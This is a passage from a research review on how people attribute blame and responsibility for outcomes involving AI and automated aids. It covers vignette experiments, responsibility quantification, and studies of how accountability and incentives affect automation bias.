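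Longin and colleagues compared an active AI with an inactive one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person. Both results could hold if an AI reduces its user's responsibility, but by less than a human colleague would. Perceived autonomy seems to explain part of this difference. Participants saw the employee as more autonomous relative to the AI than relative to a colleague, and in a statistical model this accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the employee's responsibility rating. The model cannot prove that participants judged autonomy before responsibility.

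### Perceived minds and human likeness

People may also blame an AI more if they think it has something like a mind. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), tested this in three studies, using data collected in January and February 2022. In the first, 180 people read vignettes inspired by real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company.

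Joo then varied the AI's description. In one vignette, an AI decided who would get COVID-19 vaccines first and favoured people of high status. Some participants read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and hiking and had a dog. These details raised blame for the AI by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale but did not lower blame for anyone else. In a third study, 101 people again divided up 100% of the blame, and this time a human-like description raised the AI's share and lowered the company's.

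Joo sees the lower share for the company as an early sign that firms could use an AI as a scapegoat. The evidence for this is thin. The company's share fell only in the two studies where the percentages had to add up to 100, which forced a trade-off. In the third study, both changes met the usual threshold for significance only in one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in just the predicted direction. Even when the AI was described as human-like, participants gave it a smaller share than the company.

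Changing only a machine's label can make people blame it more. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, wrote 24 short accident reports, including one in which a metal rod impales a car worker's shoulder. Participants blamed the equipment about 0.3 points more, on a seven-point scale, when the report called it an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine". They blamed the manager in charge of safety equally either way. Participants also saw more agency, meaning the capacity to plan and choose, in the "autonomous robot", and those who saw more agency assigned more blame.

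The two research groups' findings differ on how much it matters whether a machine seems able to feel. In Joo's first study, this perceived capacity predicted responsibility more strongly than agency did, whereas Dawtry and Callan found no evidence that it helped explain why people blamed robots more. But their label did not make the equipment seem any more capable of feeling, so their experiment could hardly show the effect of such a change. Tay's coffee and dog did make Tay seem more capable of feeling. Human likeness doesn't always matter, though. Longin and colleagues' participants held a talking assistant no more responsible than a vibrating steering wheel.

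### Whether explanations reduce blame

Some scholars hope that explanations from AI systems for their decisions will make it easier to hold the right people responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested this in three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, an AI rejects a woman called Taylor for a programming job. Depending on the version, the AI gives no reason, cites her lack of experience, or says it rejected her because she is a woman. In the other two, a hospital's AI gives Taylor low priority in the emergency room, and she either gets medication after a long wait or dies. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer and the organisation that used it, each from 0 to 6.

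An explanation by itself did not change how much people blamed the developer, the organisation or the AI. A discriminatory explanation raised blame most for the developer, somewhat less for the organisation, and hardly at all for the AI. Taylor's death mainly raised blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. Developers influence how a system reaches its decisions, while the organisation decides where to use it and so how much harm a mistake can do. They did not test whether perceived control explains the pattern.

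The first of two mushroom-picking experiments found that explanations reduced blame for the AI. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, had 410 people use an app that classified mushrooms in 15 photographs as edible or not. For about half of them, the app also explained its classifications by highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced them and showing similar examples. Everyone then imagined following the AI's advice and giving a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. They were judging their own imagined mistake, so they were not strictly observers. Those who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (3.72 against 4.15 on a seven-point scale) but did not blame themselves significantly more.

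A second experiment, with 501 people, did not replicate this result. It tested three kinds of explanation separately, with ten mushrooms instead of 15, and none significantly changed how much participants blamed the AI. The estimated reductions in blame were small, from 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 in the first experiment. The margin of error around each estimate included 0.25, so the second experiment does not rule out the first result, but it does make a large effect unlikely.

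In the hiring and hospital studies, Taylor's AI explained the decision that participants judged, whereas the mushroom pickers had seen explanations for other mushrooms but not for the one that poisoned their friend. If explanations did lower blame in the first mushroom experiment, they may have done so by changing people's general impression of the app, or of their own ability to spot its errors. The follow-up modestly supports the second possibility, since people who thought they could have recognised the wrong classification blamed themselves slightly more (r = 0.17). Together, the studies suggest that explaining a decision has little effect on blame for the AI, and that an explanation matters more when it reveals something a developer or user should have prevented.

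### The belief that an AI only follows its programming

Many of Lima and colleagues' participants justified sparing the AI by writing that people had developed it or that it had acted as its programming required, reasons unrelated to what it had done to Taylor. The researchers sorted 993 written justifications by reason. After controlling for other reasons, participants who mentioned programming gave the AI about one point less blame on the seven-point scale. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it 1.4 points less, and those who stressed the machine's own part in the decision gave it 1.8 points more. A model that included these reasons explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3% for a model without them.

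These figures probably overstate how much the beliefs matter. Participants wrote their reasons to justify ratings they had just given, and someone who has given an AI no blame is likely to write that software cannot deserve any. A better test would change the belief and see whether blame changed too. Lima and colleagues tried this in their third study by telling some participants that the AI had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This made little or no difference to how autonomous the AI seemed, and blame did not change. A sentence or two may not be enough to shift the belief, so its effect on blame is still uncertain.

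People who blame an AI do not seem to blame its developer any less. Participants whose justifications stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more. In the second mushroom experiment, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (r = 0.63), while their blame for the AI was unrelated to their blame for themselves (r = 0.01). Some people may treat an AI and its developer as a single party, or hold the developer responsible for the AI as they would hold a manager responsible for an employee. These results differ from the trade-off that Meier and colleagues found, but the two agents in that study acted independently and neither had made the other.

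The same experiment offers only limited support for the idea that people blame an AI more because they think it has a mind. People who thought the AI had a mind or intentions tended to hold it more responsible for its actions, and those who held it more responsible tended to blame it more (r = 0.30). But perceived mind and intention had almost no direct correlation with blame, and Leichtmann and colleagues conclude that any link is indirect. Participants generally doubted that the AI had a mind, rating the idea 2 out of 5 on average.

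### Attribution without reliance

Like other vignette studies, these cannot show whether attribution changes how people use AI. The mushroom pickers did use an app, but they assigned blame after their last classification, so it could not affect their choices. Joo's second study also gives reason to doubt that reliance changes with blame. Participants who read the human-like descriptions blamed the AI more but liked and trusted it just as much as the others did.

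## How users explain their own successes and failures with AI

Users have more reason than observers to slant an explanation, because the explanation affects how they see themselves and how others see them. In *Are Computers Scapegoats?*, Moon and Nass (1998) asked when users blame a computer for a failure and when they credit it for a success. They predicted that users would show less self-serving bias if the computer's personality resembled their own, and that users with more control would attribute the outcome more to themselves. Later experiments fit the prediction about control fairly well, but give little sign that users routinely treat computers as scapegoats.

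### Winning and losing with software

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 college students to find three hidden treasures with the help of a phone app, which they encouraged the students to think of as an intelligent teammate. When the students came back, each received a rank of either first or 68th out of 74 players, which the researchers had assigned at random. Random assignment is an advantage because people who succeed with an aid in ordinary life may simply be better at using it.

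On average, winning or losing made no statistically significant difference to how responsible the students held the app or themselves, although the difference in their ratings of themselves came close (p = 0.06). More sociable students gave similar ratings whether they won or lost. Less sociable students attributed more of the outcome to themselves after winning than after losing, as self-serving bias predicts. But they also attributed less to the app after losing, when the bias predicts they would blame it more. Jia and colleagues suggest that these students may have seen the whole team as having failed.

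With only 31 people, such differences between subgroups could easily be due to chance. The questions also measured credit and blame only indirectly. Students rated whether the app "deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they themselves had felt in control of the game, but someone can think an app acted deliberately without blaming it. Losing a treasure hunt also matters little, so the students had little to excuse. The researchers asked whether students wanted to tell friends about the game, but not whether they would use the app again, as studies of service robots have done.

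Self-serving bias was also inconsistent among users of Microsoft's interface agents, which are software helpers that offer support while someone works. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (Serenko, 2004) found that whether users took credit for successes and blamed the agent for failures depended on the kind of support it gave, and that this bias was more common with more autonomous agents. In a later study by Serenko, described by Christoforakos and colleagues, people held a computer more responsible when an agent advised them in real time than when they had only a help menu. Users can more plausibly blame an agent that steps in unasked than a menu they have to open themselves.

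People can also hold software responsible when they have no failure to excuse. In the birthday-card study, where nobody succeeded or failed, participants gave the software 3.70 out of 5 for responsibility and themselves 3.18. Some participants worked with a cartoon helper called Tom, which made the software seem more human but did not change its responsibility rating. A high responsibility rating for an AI after a failure is therefore weak evidence of scapegoating unless researchers also know how people would have rated it after a success.

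People do not necessarily feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine than when they share it with another person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a version of the dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide money with someone who has no say. Either two people or a person and a machine made the decision jointly. People felt about equally responsible and guilty with either partner. Diffusion of responsibility is still possible, since a machine may reduce a person's sense of responsibility as much as a human partner does. The result differs from that of Nyilasy and colleagues, who found that observers held an employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI.

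On this evidence, users are most likely to blame a machine when it acts on its own initiative and they have little control. There is less evidence about when they credit it. The less sociable treasure hunters credited the machine more after winning than after losing. Neither self-serving bias nor a simple trade-off between user and machine would predict this.

### Calculating how much a person contributed

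To call an explanation biased, researchers need to know what an accurate one would be. Douer and Meyer developed a way to calculate this for simple tasks. Their *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) measures causal responsibility, as distinct from the duties that an operator holds. For an aid that sorts items into two categories, they define a person's causal responsibility as

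responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X).

X is the person's decision, Y is the aid's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is how uncertain the decision is to an observer who has not seen the aid's classification, and H(X | Y) is how uncertain it is to one who has. Responsibility is 0 if the person always follows the aid, since the classification then leaves no uncertainty about the decision, and 1 if the person's decisions are unrelated to the aid's classifications.

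In an invented example, an aid marks 50 of 100 parts red for faulty and 50 green for sound. Four inspectors each reject 50 parts, so the entropy of each inspector's decisions, H(X), is 1 bit.

| Red parts rejected | Green parts rejected | Decisions against the aid | Inspector's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 49 | 1 | 2 | 14% |
| 45 | 5 | 10 | 47% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 100% |

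The inspector in the third row follows the aid 90% of the time for each colour, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Responsibility rises steeply at first, and an inspector who overrules the aid on one part in ten already has almost half.

The formula measures the inspector's influence rather than skill. An inspector who ignored the parts and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who examined every part carefully and agreed with the aid each time would score 0%, the same as one who copied the aid's answers without looking at the parts. The agreement fraction has the same weakness.

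Douer and Meyer also calculate how much responsibility a person ought to take, given the person's ability and the aid's. In their experiments, students played factory inspectors who judged items by the length of a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of sound items. Ability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so the two kinds are easier to tell apart when d′ is larger. An aid with a d′ of 1 classified 69% of each kind correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3 classified 87% correctly.

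The best policy is to reject any rectangle longer than some cutoff, and to use a lower cutoff when the aid shows red than when it shows green. The better the aid is compared with the person, the further apart the two cutoffs should be. For a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2.3, the gap should be 3.9 standard deviations. The person should then overrule the aid only for extreme rectangles, roughly 2% of items. The person's optimal responsibility is 12%.

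A person's optimal responsibility depends on how the designer sets the aid, as well as on the aid's ability. Suppose the designer sets the same aid to flag almost every defect, which makes it also flag 65% of the sound items. The person then has to sort through many false alarms, and their optimal responsibility rises from 12% to 73%.

### Actual and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these calculations on 60 students. Half had to make an easy distinction (d′ of 2.3) and half a hard one (d′ of 1). Each student did 100 trials with a good aid and 100 with a poor one, with feedback after every decision, and then rated their own contribution with each aid from 1 to 7.

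| Student's ability | Aid's ability | Optimal responsibility | Actual responsibility | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Low-ability students with the good aid took on almost four times as much responsibility as they should have. Their decisions had a combined d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the aid. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability relative to the aid's.

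Students' felt responsibility matched what they did more closely than what they should have done. Their ratings put the four situations in the same order as their actual contributions, and the two sets of figures nearly coincide after rescaling. But students seemed to base their ratings more on their opinion of the aid's ability than on their own record. In a statistical model, that opinion accounted for more of the effect on felt responsibility than their actual contribution did. A user who misjudges an aid's ability might therefore also misjudge their own share of the work.

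This result is limited evidence about credit and blame because the questions measured reliance. Students rated how much they had used the aid's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own eyes, and whether they could have done as well without them. Scales were reversed where necessary so that less reliance counted as more responsibility. The close match therefore shows that people know roughly how much they relied on a simple aid, not that feeling responsible makes them rely on it less.

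Students also rated responsibility directly, judging whether another person using the aid "remains responsible" for the classification. The average rating was 5.9 with the poor aid. With the good aid, it was 5.0 among high-ability students and 4.3 among low-ability students. The low-ability students rated their own contribution with the good aid at only 2.5, but still rated a user's responsibility slightly above the middle of the scale. People may think that a user who contributes little still has a duty to answer for the result.

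### Users and the people watching them

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer repeated the task with 30 pairs of engineering students. In each pair, an actor classified the items while an observer watched from behind. All the actors had low ability. They again took on too much responsibility, 81% instead of the optimal 69% with the poor aid and 49% instead of 12% with the good one.

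Actors and observers both thought the actor contributed less with the good aid, but observers saw a smaller difference. Actors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. At the end, both groups said the actor had relied more on the good aid, by a wide margin according to actors but only slightly according to observers.

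Actors also rated the poor aid's ability below their own (about 3.7 against 4.3), although the two were equal by design. Observers who saw the poor aid first tended to rate it above the actor, but the difference was not significant. Douer and Meyer infer that actors blamed bad outcomes more on the aid than on their own limits. But nobody asked the actors who had caused any particular error, and another explanation is possible. An actor's final decisions drew on both the rectangle and the aid, so they were probably a little better than the aid's alone. Actors who judged their own eyesight by those decisions would overrate themselves by taking credit for some of the aid's successes, without blaming it for anything.

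The observers' mistake could matter more at work, where a manager who does not see how little an operator can add to a good aid may blame the operator for an error that came from sensibly trusting the aid. In an earlier study of a factory control room, Douer, Meyer and a colleague found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the calculation justified.

### Removing the user's choices

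Douer and Meyer's students could always overrule the aid. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how responsible people feel when an AI limits their choices. In their experiment, 274 people recruited online watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Towards the end of each flight, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather, and the video stopped and showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the others as unsafe.

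On the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one failure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were. They also rated how much they had caused the outcome and how well they had understood the situation.

Participants with one selectable action felt clearly less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had caused less and known less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Faas and colleagues report a difference in ratings of the AI between the one-action and six-action groups in their results section, but summarise judgements of the AI as unchanged. Either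 way, there is little sign that participants who felt less responsible held the developer or the AI more responsible instead.

This partly supports Moon and Nass's prediction about control. With one selectable action, the AI almost completely determines what the person does, so the person's responsibility would be near zero under Douer and Meyer's formula. Two options leave more room for the person's own judgement, and six leave even more. Yet felt responsibility seems to have depended mainly on whether people had a choice at all. The study could have missed small differences between the larger sets of options, since a non-significant result does not show that the groups felt the same.

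The one-action group also decided faster and more accurately than every other group, which is unsurprising because the AI had removed all the wrong actions and left a single button to press. More surprisingly, people with two actions were not significantly more accurate than people with six, although they had a better chance of guessing correctly. Participants could reject every action but did so in less than 2% of decisions.

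These results do not show that people who feel less responsible are worse at oversight. The group that felt least responsible had the best record, although that was due to the AI. The AI made no errors until the last flight, when no overseer could have saved the drone. Participants also gave their ratings after all ten flights, too late to affect any decision. Testing whether felt responsibility affects oversight would require an AI that sometimes greys out the right action, and a measure of how people respond. A drone-rescue simulation that recorded both responsibility and reliance comes closer to this.

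The one-action group's feeling was also reasonable, since they had almost no influence on the drone's actions. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against using pseudo-choices to maintain that feeling. An employer that added a second, useless button might make an overseer feel responsible for crashes they could not prevent.

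### Students explaining answers they reached with ChatGPT

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), Ren measured self-serving attribution and reliance in the same people. In March and April 2026, 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university gave a first and then a final answer to 24 problems on logic, data interpretation and the credibility of claims. A third of them worked alone, a third consulted ChatGPT between the two answers, and a third consulted it and then answered three short questions, including what their own reason for the answer was and what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time in both groups that used it.

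After learning whether their final answer was right, students rated from 1 to 7 how far the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren averaged ability and effort into an internal score, and AI advice and difficulty into an external score. The self-serving index is

½ × [(internal − external, after correct answers) + (external − internal, after wrong answers)].

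An invented student might give these average ratings:

| Final answers | Ability | Effort | Internal | AI advice | Difficulty | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |

The index is ½ × [(5.5 − 4.5) + (5.0 − 5.0)] = 0.5. This equals half the fall in the internal score from success to failure plus half the rise in the external score, or ½ × [0.5 + 0.5]. Only changes between success and failure count, so a student who always gives ChatGPT a high rating scores zero. Scores can range from −6 to 6.

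Students who used ChatGPT without the questions averaged 0.42 on this measure and those who answered the questions averaged 0.21, so both groups were slightly self-serving. After wrong answers, students who had not answered the questions attributed the result to the AI's advice 0.46 points more than the others did. The questions also made students less likely to accept ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. They accepted 39.7% of them with the questions and 62.4% without.

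A higher index can reflect accurate blame as well as excuses, because a student who was misled by ChatGPT is partly right to blame it. Students who had not answered the questions accepted more wrong advice, so more of their errors involved ChatGPT, and an accurate account of those errors would raise their index. To separate accurate blame from excuses, Ren could compare the ratings for errors that ChatGPT recommended with those for errors that students made against its advice.

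The index correlated modestly with both reliance and confidence. Across the two groups that used ChatGPT, its correlation was 0.27 with how often students' final answers matched ChatGPT's, 0.34 with how often they accepted wrong advice, and 0.22 with confidence in their final answers. Combining the groups inflates these correlations somewhat, because the questions lowered the averages of all four measures. Within the groups, the correlations are about 0.23, 0.29 and 0.20, based on a rough calculation from the published averages.

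Ren's figure for overall reliance is questionable because it does not fit the other results. Ren reports that final answers matched ChatGPT's 59% of the time among students who had not answered the questions. But these students were right 72.4% of the time, ChatGPT was right 66.3% of the time, and the students accepted 62.4% of its wrong advice. Together, these numbers imply that their answers matched ChatGPT's on at least about 81% of problems. The correlation with accepting wrong advice is safer to use, although accurate blame would produce this correlation more easily than the others.

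Still, Ren found that a higher index went with more reliance, whereas the self-serving account implies that it should go with less. This finding fits Maier's suggestion that misattributing success goes with excessive dependence. Confidence might link the two, since a student who feels surer of an answer may both check it less and claim more credit when it turns out right. Students who used ChatGPT without the questions ended with an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 68 for those who worked alone.

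These results do not show that self-serving explanations changed how students used ChatGPT. Students explained each result only after giving their final answer, and the reflection questions could have reduced both the bias and the acceptance of wrong advice without either affecting the other. Because each student worked through a series of problems, explaining one result could have influenced reliance on the next problem. But Ren did not test whether students who blamed ChatGPT for an error on one problem were less likely to follow it on the next one.

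## What happens when people are held accountable or can shift the blame

People gave most of the ratings in the last section after a task, so the ratings could not have affected how they did it. In other experiments, researchers tell participants beforehand that they will have to justify their performance, then count how often they make errors by relying on an automated aid. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether expecting to answer for a result changes reliance, because the researchers decide who is accountable. The first ones, in the 1990s, used simulated flight, and later researchers have only partly reproduced their results.

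### Students in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges and map could not.

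On average, these students missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid's six wrong instructions led to even more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that the instructions were wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid was still useful. The first and last rows of this table show the average number of correct responses, and the middle row shows the difference between them.

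| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. In a real cockpit, whether the aid helped overall would depend on how serious the twelve exceptions were.

Skitka also asked the students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66), as the diffusion-of-responsibility account predicts. But students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (r = 0.44 and 0.59), and the published correlations cannot separate the effect of a reduced sense of responsibility from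 that of a high opinion of the aid. The students also answered after their last flight, so some who agreed may have meant only that they had let the aid watch the gauges, not that they expected it to take any blame.

On average, students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, well below the true figure, and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so overestimating the aid does not explain the errors of the group as a whole. However, individual students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (r = −0.44). One sentence in Skitka's summary reverses this relation, but the negative correlation is clear.

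In a second experiment with 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. The pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all conditions, solo pilots and pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, and made an average of 3.25 commission errors in the six cases where it gave wrong instructions.

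That is a poor result for the pairs. Someone who misses 1.85 events out of six misses about 31% of them, so two such people watching independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 events out of six. Real pairs could not do quite so well, because some events are probably harder for everyone to spot, but the second person still seems to have added very little. Perhaps the arithmetic kept the co-pilots busy, or perhaps each student left the watching to the other. Skitka measured errors, not feelings of responsibility, so either explanation is possible.

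The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for students who could check and 3.31 for those who had to. An order to check, or the word "Verify" next to every instruction, had no significant effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Telling people what tends to go wrong therefore did more than giving them a duty to check, and the same pattern appeared with an AI hiring tool more than two decades later.

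### Having to justify one's performance

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of an AI hiring tool by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, reports that the accountable participants in the flight simulation also checked the automation more.

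The experiment is more informative than a comparison of accountable and unaccountable people because it specifies what people had to answer for. People who have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance have reason to look at the gauges, but people accountable for something else might not. For instance, an operator who has to justify only slow responses would have good reason to obey the aid at once.

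Participants may have checked more for reasons other than expecting blame. Skitka and colleagues understood accountability broadly, as pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complex ways. That pressure could come from fear of blame, but also from wanting to look competent or having to prepare an explanation. Wilkins (2019), in a master's thesis titled *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, adds that in earlier studies the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed nearby. Participants may have been responding partly to that person, and supervisors at work are rarely so close.

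In a related experiment with professional pilots, making them accountable also had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials, and they flew scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. But when the researchers looked at the data again, they found that pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors than the others. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise found less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable.

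The second result from the pilots is only a correlation, because nobody assigned pilots at random to feel accountable. A careful pilot may both feel accountable and check more, without either causing the other. Or pilots may have described themselves as accountable because they had checked thoroughly. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing that the planned one had failed, which raises the risk that the result arose by chance. Pilots' explanations of their decisions were not very reliable either, because many "remembered" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there.

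The instruction might work on students and not on pilots because airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, so a researcher's request for a justification adds little. Students in a laboratory start with almost no accountability, so the same request makes a bigger difference to them. If this is right, the 2000 experiment's findings apply more to people with nothing at stake than to professionals. The pilots' result does not prove this explanation, since a non-significant effect may still be real but modest.

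### Later tests, including one with an AI hiring tool

Wilkins searched the literature in 2019 and found only two published studies of accountability in human–automation interaction. One was the 2000 accountability experiment. The other was *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), in which 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

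That result supports the earlier one, but the sample was small for a design with four groups. Total identification errors also include mistakes that people would have made without any aid, so accountable students may have made fewer errors because they searched more carefully, rather than because they were quicker to reject bad advice.

Wilkins's own experiment had 40 people play a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores. But they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their play, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability. Being recorded may have mattered as much as expecting an interview. The simulation also gave people no wrong advice to follow, so it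 did not test automation bias.

Kupfer and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2000 experiment with a tool labelled as AI. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages, and the software recorded every page they visited.

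All participants received basic instructions. One group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These are the results for the first job:

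| Instructions | Detailed pages visited | Correct applicants chosen (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Responsibility for the decision | 10.5 | 4.2 |

The warning significantly increased the number of detailed pages people opened, but responsibility did not. For the second job, too, the warned group did some kinds of checking more than the control group, while the responsible group did not differ significantly from it. No group chose significantly better applicants than another. The task was probably too easy to show a difference, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Participants who visited more of the individual pages did choose better.

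Reading about their responsibility affected what participants said about why they checked the dashboard, but the software recorded no significant increase in checking. Participants rated how far they agreed that they had checked because they felt responsible under data protection law. The responsible group scored 3.5 out of 5 on average, and the control group 2.6. An employer who asked staff whether they took their oversight duties seriously might be misled by their answers.

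Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they reach a decision, but not when they answer for its outcome. Other research supports this distinction, but it doesn't explain their own result well, because the responsible group expected questions about its reasoning. Their other explanation is more convincing. Students in an experiment expect to be evaluated anyway, so the control group may have felt accountable too. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of responsibility runs from about four fewer pages visited to eight more. The warning's effect of about seven extra pages lies within that range, so responsibility might have worked nearly as well.

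Together, these studies provide weak support for the general claim that accountability reduces automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the size and persistence of the bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". It gives the example of a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A duty to check may fail simply because it doesn't make checking less tedious.

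### Paying for mistakes

Researchers can also pay people less for errors, and there is some reason to expect this to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists four studies that found no automation bias, all of which gave experts a task from their own field. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers who knew little about the task and gained nothing by doing it carefully. The survey infers that much of the bias in such experiments comes from a lack of incentive to review the AI's recommendations. But experts also know more, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having something at stake.

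Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the stakes directly. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model that the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. Several stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often current AI gives it.

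In the first two experiments, with no money at stake, people declined 36% and 44% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could ask one. In the other three, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Two of these three experiments let participants choose whether to see the AI's answer, and the stakes made them ask for it less often, 4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other.

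In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The shares of wrong answers here were calculated from the other two columns by subtraction.

| AI advice | Money at stake | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| None | Yes | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Shown | No | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| Shown | Yes | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Stakes doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice and cut wrong answers by 13 percentage points. The advice was the same with and without stakes, so people must have treated it differently. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people overrode it more often, but they did not report how often participants gave the exact answer the AI suggested or record whether anyone looked answers up elsewhere. If stakes had mainly led people to look answers up, those without AI should also have got more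 right. They did in the first experiment with stakes, but not in the other two.

The improvement was small compared with the damage. Under the announced payment rule, someone with the average results in the last row would lose about 39 cents over six questions, and the average person without AI would lose about 4 cents. Someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

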